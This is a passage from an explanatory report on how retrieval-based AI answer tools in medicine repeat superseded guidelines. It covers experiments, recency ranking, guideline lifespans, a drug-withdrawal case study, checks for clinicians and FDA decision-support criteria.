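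Tests of the models' internals fit this account. When the researchers copied the large models' internal state at the question's date from one prompt to the other, the preferred answer changed too. Copying the state at the document's date barely affected the answer. The components involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. Developers can conclude that large models can apply an end date when they have one, but that a publication date is a poor substitute.

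The prompt also asked the model to judge whether the evidence applied, which an ordinary clinical question would not. Large models might overlook a boundary more often when it appears in the middle of a long guideline.

A general tendency to flag documents as possibly outdated doesn't seem to be enough to prevent wrong answers. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without them. Qwen2.5-7B mostly labeled outdated documents as uncertain, and it gave wrong answers about as often.

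### Ranking newer documents first

A system could also keep old documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that scores each document as

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier guidance

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. In this invented example, none of the documents earns the extra 0.1:

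| Document | Similarity | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 edition | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2016 edition | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 2010 edition | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

A search by similarity alone would return the 2010 edition, while the re-ranker returns the 2024 one. Editions of the same guideline tend to have similar wording, so the date nearly always determines which one the re-ranker returns.

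The team tested this on medicine and law, with one current and two outdated documents for each question. When the dates were accurate, poisoning fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. But the models still answered 53% to 61% of the questions incorrectly. These rates seem to cover every question, including those the models would have got wrong without a document.

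Without dates, the effect ranged from a 4.0-point improvement to a 1.1-point deterioration, and none of the changes was significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any subject, because the date dominates the score. This was worse than ignoring dates. Incorrect dates could arise when a web page shows the day of its last layout change as its publication date.

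In an earlier and more idealized test, a rule to prefer newer documents cut poisoning to zero, from 16 of 66 answers for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for Claude. Ahmed and colleagues don't consider these results realistic.

Javadi and colleagues use a similar formula, which adds a score for publication year to measures of relevance and variety. They say this score favors documents from different periods, but as written it is highest for the newest document. Because a formula like this measures age and not validity, it can also rank a newer, weaker study above an old recommendation that still holds.

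### What one-line documents leave out

The main weakness of the poisoning experiments is that the documents barely resembled real guidelines. With the neutral heading, the model received a single line with the year and the old recommendation. A real guideline also has an issuing body, an explanation, exceptions for certain patients and sometimes a notice that a newer version exists. A real search would also return several documents, perhaps including the current guideline.

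Bergamaschi and colleagues used full monographs, and superseded ones still lowered every model's score, so the harm is not limited to one-line documents. But full monographs with the current guidance brought adherence to about 86%, while one-line documents corrected 97% to 100% of errors. The models and questions were different, but a model plausibly follows a recommendation more easily when no other text surrounds it. Bergamaschi and colleagues also tested a larger set of cases, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance 96.2% of the time with a condensed excerpt and 92.4% with the full monograph. One-line documents therefore probably exaggerate how readily models follow both current and outdated guidance.

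The rates under neutral wording, the condition closest to ordinary use, come from only two small models, each tested on about 50 medical questions. There is no comparable figure for GPT-5.5. The models also weren't asked for citations, so the experiments can't show how often a model would cite the outdated document it had followed.

### Ignoring documents and trusting them too much

In the value-substitution experiments, models sometimes still answered with a fact learned in training after every passage had been changed to give a different value. In the poisoning experiments, one line of text made them switch from correct answers to wrong ones. The same model can do both, depending on the prompt, the task and how strongly it learned the fact.

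An instruction in the prompt to follow the document doubled the poisoning rate in both small models. Jeripity Venkata found that instructions had a larger effect on whether models repeated invented facts.

*ClashEval* found that models are less likely to follow a document when they are more confident in their own answer. TempoMed-Bench shows that models recall recent guidelines least well, so they should be most likely to follow documents on recently changed recommendations. This helps when the search returns the new guideline, but it makes the model more likely to repeat outdated advice when the search returns the old one.

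Models also tend to reject implausible values, but they will often fail to reject outdated guidance because a treatment that was standard five years ago still looks plausible.

Outdated software documents overturned far fewer answers than outdated medical ones, even with the same instruction. Ahmed and colleagues don't establish why. With long documents, a model that seems to ignore the guidance may have failed to find the relevant passage, which would explain why Gemini did better with excerpts.

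These influences make it hard to correct both errors with one instruction. Telling a model to rely on its documents helps when its memory is outdated and the document is current, but hurts in the reverse case. Suppose a model's memory is right on 70% of questions, the retrieved document is current on 90%, and the two are independent. A model that always follows the document will be right 90% of the time. A model that always picked the current source would be right unless both were outdated, or 97% of the time. If only 60% of the documents were current, as might happen in a search of the open web, a model that always followed them would be less accurate than one that never searched, which would still be right 70% of the time.

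## How clinicians can judge whether the guidance is current

When a model bases its answer on a superseded document and cites it, the answer matches the document, and neither shows that the advice has changed. A reader can only find out by checking another source. How often that is worth doing depends on how quickly medical recommendations go out of date.

### How long recommendations last

The best-known estimate of how long guidelines stay valid comes from *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), which assessed 17 guidelines from a US government agency. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, its estimate was that at least one guideline in ten goes out of date within 3.6 years, and roughly half within 5.8 years. *Lifespan of COVID-19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues,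 2024) reports that an analysis of guidelines from NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, found a similar median lifespan of five years.

These figures are for whole guidelines. A guideline that needs revision may still contain many sound recommendations, so the figures don't give the chance that a particular one is wrong. *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, a plan for a study of individual recommendations, counts the time a recommendation stays current from the start of the search for evidence, rather than from publication, until the first key study that could change it appears. By that definition, a recommendation is already some months old when it is published, and it can become obsolete long before anyone revises it.

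Many guidelines carry a scheduled review date. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) point out in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that a guideline in a fast-moving field can go out of date before its review is due.

Living guidelines are meant to close that gap. Their publishers look for new evidence continually and update individual recommendations without waiting for a full revision. McFarlane and colleagues, who work at NICE, followed 1,182 recommendations in its 26 living guidelines on COVID-19 between March 2020 and August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days. Recommendations about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, and a quarter of them lasted 161 days or less.

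The overall median is a poor guide to the rest of medicine, because more than half of the recommendations were about organizing services during the pandemic, and NICE often withdrew those. The drug figure is more relevant to clinical questions, although few treatments change as quickly as COVID-19 treatments did in those years. Some updates were trivial, such as a new link.

Living guidelines shorten the time that outdated advice stays on the publisher's page, but they also make saved copies go out of date sooner. An AI tool that indexed one of these guidelines in January could be citing replaced text by June, under the same title and web address. The publisher's page can be out of date too. Even when working unusually fast, NICE took an average of 29 days from flagging a recommendation to publishing the change.

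Besides new research, NICE acts on changes in law or policy, drug withdrawals, safety warnings, and data showing that a disease has become more or less dangerous. These can also end a recommendation, and a tool that searches only journal articles could easily miss them.

### Six dates that are easy to confuse

A reader who wants to know whether an answer is current may come across several dates:

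| Date | What it tells the reader | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | When the document came out | The advice may have changed since |
| Last evidence search | How recent the studies behind it can be | It may be many months before publication |
| Last review | When the publisher last checked it | The review may have covered only some sections |
| Index update | When the AI tool last refreshed its documents | A fresh index can still contain old documents |
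| Training cutoff | When the model's training data ends | The model may not have learned guidance from before that date |
| Validity boundary | When the recommendation stopped applying | The old document usually doesn't contain it |

The validity boundary, the date a guideline is replaced, is the hardest of these dates to find. No one can know it when the guideline is written, so it appears in the old document only if the publisher later adds a notice. Otherwise it is in the newer edition, or in an announcement that the search may not have returned.

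Guideline publishers show several of the other dates. The European Association of Urology (2025) states that the literature search for its 2025 guideline on muscle-invasive bladder cancer covered May 1, 2023 to May 1, 2024. The search therefore closed at least eight months before the guideline came out. The association's guidelines on this cancer also give the month of the edition on the title page and include a section on publication history and changes.

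No published survey seems to cover which dates medical answer tools display. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that a useful system would keep the time it generated an answer, the model's knowledge cutoff or the time of retrieval, and the reason for any later correction. But a clinician could easily take "Retrieved today" next to a 2019 guideline to mean that its advice still applies, when it means only that the page was still online today.

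### What a reader can detect

Whether the cited document is current and whether it produced the answer are separate matters, which gives four cases. This table shows what the reader would find on opening the document, assuming that the model didn't misread it:

| | The document produced the answer | The answer came from memory |
|---|---|---|
| **The document is current** | They agree, and the answer is current | They agree if the model's memory is current, and conflict if it is outdated |
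| **The document is superseded** | They agree, and the answer is outdated | They agree if the model remembers the same old advice, and conflict if it remembers the current advice |

The answer and the document can agree in all four cases, so agreement doesn't show that the advice is current.

When a model answers from outdated memory but cites a current document, the error is the easiest kind to catch, because a reader who finds the relevant passage will see that it contradicts the answer. But vague wording can hide the conflict. The data of Guan and colleagues include an example about people with rectal cancer whose tumor has apparently disappeared after initial treatment. In 2021, a guideline from Spanish cancer groups advised restricting "watch-and-wait", which means monitoring the patient instead of operating, to clinical trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 edition endorses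 it for patients with a well-documented complete response. If a model relies on its memory of the 2021 advice and writes that watch-and-wait "may be considered in selected patients", a reader who opens the 2025 edition will find watch-and-wait there and may conclude that the citation supports the answer.

When the model has faithfully followed a superseded document, a clinician who reads that document sees that the answer reports its recommendation accurately and becomes more confident in outdated advice.

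In the remaining kind of conflict, the AI's answer from memory is correct and the document has been superseded. A careful reader who assumes the document is right would replace good advice with bad. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but the reader needs to know whether the document is current before deciding which to believe.

A reader can avoid most of this by comparing the answer with the latest recommendation from the body that issues the guideline, whatever document the tool cited. If they agree, the answer is current. If they conflict, the answer is outdated or the model made another mistake. This works in all four cases, even when the reader doesn't know where the answer came from.

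### A drug that lost one of its approvals

Sacituzumab govitecan (Trodelvy) is a cancer drug made of a chemotherapy agent attached to an antibody. OncLive's *Gilead to Withdraw US Indication for Sacituzumab Govitecan in Metastatic Urothelial Cancer* reports that the FDA approved it on April 13, 2021, for advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. This was an accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence, usually on condition that a later trial confirms the benefit. According to *Overcoming resistance in advanced urothelial carcinoma*, the early evidence was a trial without a comparison group, in which tumors shrank in 28% of patients.

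The confirming trial, TROPiCS-04, compared the drug with standard chemotherapy. The drug shrank tumors in more patients (23% against 14%) but didn't help patients live significantly longer. More patients on the drug died of complications from low white blood cell counts, mostly in the first month. On October 18, 2024, the manufacturer announced that it planned to withdraw the drug's approval for urothelial cancer (Gilead, 2024). Its other approvals were unaffected.

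The European Association of Urology then removed its recommendations on the drug from the 2025 guideline and gave the withdrawal as the reason. The literature search for that edition had closed in May 2024, so the panel must have learned of the withdrawal another way. A reader who judged the guideline by its search date would have thought it less current on this point than it was.

Suppose that in the middle of 2025 a clinician asked an AI tool whether the drug had US approval for urothelial cancer. The tool might have cited *Antibody-drug conjugates combinations in cancer treatment*, a review from June 2024 that describes the drug as FDA-approved for breast and urothelial cancer. That was true when the review came out. These are the results the clinician would have got from various checks:

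| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the cited review support the answer? | Yes |
| Is the review recent? | Yes, about a year old |
| Does the drug have FDA approval? | Yes, for other uses |
| Does it have approval for urothelial cancer? | No, Gilead withdrew it |
| Does the 2025 European guideline recommend it? | No, the association removed the recommendations |

The citation would have passed an entailment check, and a search that favored newer documents would have ranked the review above anything from the years just after the approval. Even in December 2026, the review is only two and a half years old, less than the three years Shekelle's team suggested between reassessments, so a rule of thumb based on age would not have flagged it.

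Checking only whether the drug has FDA approval misses that Gilead withdrew one use of it, so the clinician had to check approval for that use. Checking the guideline works, but a reader who finds no recommendation for the drug in the 2025 edition might assume that the panel hadn't considered it yet. The list of changes shows that the panel removed the recommendation.

The example also shows that the date an answer stops being valid depends on what it claims. "This use has FDA approval" became false when the withdrawal took effect, while "The European guideline recommends it" stayed true until the 2025 edition, at least ten weeks after Gilead's announcement. The recommendation was obsolete as soon as the trial's results were published, by the definition in *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*. Between those dates, a clinician could find official support for a treatment that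 had already failed its main test.

The 2025 guideline is now out of date, because van der Heijden, Bruins and colleagues (2026) published a new edition of the *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* in March. The removal may still be correct even if an AI answer cites the 2025 edition for it. A new edition usually keeps most but not all of the old recommendations, so the clinician still has to look up the specific one.

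### Five checks, in order

The steps below combine published advice with the reasons that the bladder cancer example and the earlier experiments supply.

1. Open the website of the body that issued the guidance, without relying on the tool's link or summary. The link may lead to an old edition or to an article that describes the guideline. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, advise going to the issuing society, regulator, public health agency or institution, and confirming the population, version and date.
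2. Look for a newer edition, a withdrawal notice and a list of changes. This is the step that exposes a faithful citation of a superseded document.
3. Compare the exact recommendation and the patients it covers. Huang and colleagues note that revisions to cancer guidelines are often small and highly conditional. In the watch-and-wait example, both editions discuss the same approach, and only the strength of the advice and the group of patients differ.
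4. For a drug or device, check that the regulator still approves this particular use. The clinician should check the regulator for the country where the patient is. The European panel acted on a US decision, but approvals often differ between countries.
5. Ask the tool again in a new conversation, giving the date, the country and the patient group. If the clinician has found an end date for the old advice, the question should include it.

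The new conversation matters because, in Jeripity Venkata's experiments, models followed a document less often when their own earlier answer was in the conversation. A more specific question may also lead the tool to better documents. This step comes last because the new answer needs the same checks as the old one. A clinician who has finished the other four steps may not need it.

An AI answer often contains several claims that need different sources. Colson and Ballard illustrate this with an invented statement that a 2026 guideline recommends "Drug X" as first-line treatment for all adults with a condition, that the drug is safe at the usual dose for patients with kidney problems, and that this patient should start it today. The guideline can confirm the recommendation and the population but may refer readers elsewhere for the dose. A drug reference can confirm the dose, but not whether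 the treatment suits the patient. They suggest judging each claim separately, because a reader who has verified one sentence tends to trust the sentences around it.

Clinicians can't check every sentence this way, so Colson and Ballard recommend more checking when guidance changes often or an error could cause serious harm. Drug recommendations often meet both conditions. In NICE's COVID-19 guidelines, they had the second-shortest median lifespan, after a group of ten recommendations about prognosis. A clinician with time for only one check should usually open the issuing body's latest guideline, although the regulator may have newer information about a recently approved drug.

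### How much of this researchers have tested

None of the published sources tests the five steps as a procedure. Colson and Ballard describe their framework as an educational model that they have not validated, and propose studies to compare it with simply telling learners to verify what an AI writes. *When fluency outpaces provenance* sets out a broader framework in which users inspect the evidence, compare independent sources, adjust their trust and consult an expert when necessary. The paper states that nobody has validated this framework either.

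There is better evidence that clinicians need some procedure. Colson and Ballard cite a study in which final-year medical students correctly evaluated a median of 56% of AI answers when they also had to justify their verdicts. In another, general practice trainees were right only 55% of the time when identifying errors that researchers had planted. These results show that medical training and careful reading aren't enough, but not whether opening the guideline would have raised the scores, or by how much.

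Asking again with the date is the step with the most direct evidence, but the results are discouraging. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, dates alone barely changed the models' answers. When Guan and colleagues asked about an earlier year, models often gave the wrong recommendation. Stating when the old advice ended worked very well with large models, but a clinician who knows that date already has the most important information.

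The other steps rest on logic. A superseded guideline can't contain the newer recommendation, so a reader has to look outside it. But a trial is needed to show whether clinicians can find the right page quickly, recognize a relevant change and do this often enough to matter.

Clinicians may lack the time or access to check whether guidance is current. For *Identifying primary care clinicians’ preferences for, barriers to, and facilitators of information-seeking*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten doctors and ten nurses in Singapore in 2019. Most looked up clinical information every day while seeing patients, but they complained of too little time, poor search functions and limited access to medical literature. One nurse described trying several keywords before finding the right guideline on the internal network. Some nurses also said that the guidelines were outdated. The sample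 was small, and most participants worked in clinics that had cut their desktop computers off from the internet, so access is probably easier elsewhere. Lack of time is a more general problem, and Colson and Ballard acknowledge that their full method may be impractical in urgent care.

A clinician who completes the checks will know whether current guidance supports the recommendation for this kind of patient, which is normally enough to decide whether to rely on the answer. The checks don't show whether the patient wants the treatment or whether the guideline panel judged the evidence well. For example, sacituzumab govitecan's loss of approval doesn't settle whether the drug could help some patients. In the TROPiCS-04 trial, only 21% of patients on the drug received preventive treatment for low white blood cell counts, and *Overcoming resistance in advanced urothelial carcinoma* suggests that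 the early deaths may have contributed to the negative result.

The checks also don't show whether the answer came from the document or from the model's training. The clinician can make a sound decision without knowing this, but the people who maintain the tool need to know it to tell whether replacing a document in the index would correct the answer.

### The FDA's test for independent review

US law makes a clinician's ability to check the basis of a recommendation part of the definition of a medical device. Software that meets the definition is subject to FDA regulation. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from it, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

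1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from certain devices.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

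The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software is a small example of the versioning problem. It replaced a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA updated the guidance on January 6, 2026, and later that month removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from two pages, so a copy labeled "January 2026" could be either text.

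Most AI answer tools cite sources, so a developer might hope that the citations satisfy the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends considerably more:

| What the FDA recommends | What a bare list of citations provides |
|---|---|
| Sources identified, with a date or version for guidelines | The source, and sometimes a date |
| Sources available to the user | A link, though the full text may require a subscription |
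| An explanation of how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria | Nothing |
| A warning about missing or unexpected patient information | Nothing |
| A plain description of how the developer built and validated the software | Nothing |

In one FDA example, software that lists treatment options for kidney failure meets the criterion if, among other things, it identifies the guidelines it implements, explains how the patient matches their criteria and indicates any missing information. In another, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails, although its purpose, users and inputs are clear, because it doesn't give users the full study reports or identify relevant drug-label warnings and the studies that best match the patient.

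For a question about a particular patient, a list of citations alone would therefore probably not meet the criterion. It comes closer for a general question, such as what the guidelines recommend for a disease, because there are no patient details to match. This isn't a ruling on any product, since the guidance is nonbinding, developers may meet the criterion in other ways, and many tools provide more than a list.

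The "basis" of a recommendation is harder to define for systems that combine retrieval with a model's memory. It could mean the evidence that justifies the recommendation or whatever led the software to it. Under the first meaning, a citation can satisfy the criterion even when the model answered from memory, because the clinician can read the guideline and reach an independent judgment. Under the second, citations aren't enough, because no list of them can establish what led the software to the recommendation.

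The law's stated purpose favors the first meaning, since a clinician who has verified the recommendation against a sound guideline isn't relying primarily on the software. Some of the FDA's wording supports the second. The FDA refers to studies "being relied upon", and it rejects a mammography program partly because clinicians can't see which key variables influenced its recommendations. For software that applies written rules, the two meanings usually coincide, because the guideline on the screen is the one the programmers encoded. They can differ for an AI tool that selects its citations after determining its answer.

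The criterion also depends on clinicians having time to read. The FDA excludes software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its suggestions and may follow them too readily. But the FDA judges software by its intended use, so a tool could satisfy the criterion by making its sources easy to inspect, even if few clinicians inspected them. No published study reports how often they do.

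The FDA guidance's weaker rule on currency is to show a date or version for clinical guidelines. A date would not have helped with sacituzumab govitecan, since the misleading review was recent. A stronger rule, in a footnote about drug information, is that developers should keep their sources up to date and give users a way to reach current information, for example through a direct link to DailyMed, a database of drug labels. For the bladder cancer question, a link to the current label would have been more useful than the citation, because the clinician could have checked whether the approved uses included urothelial cancer.
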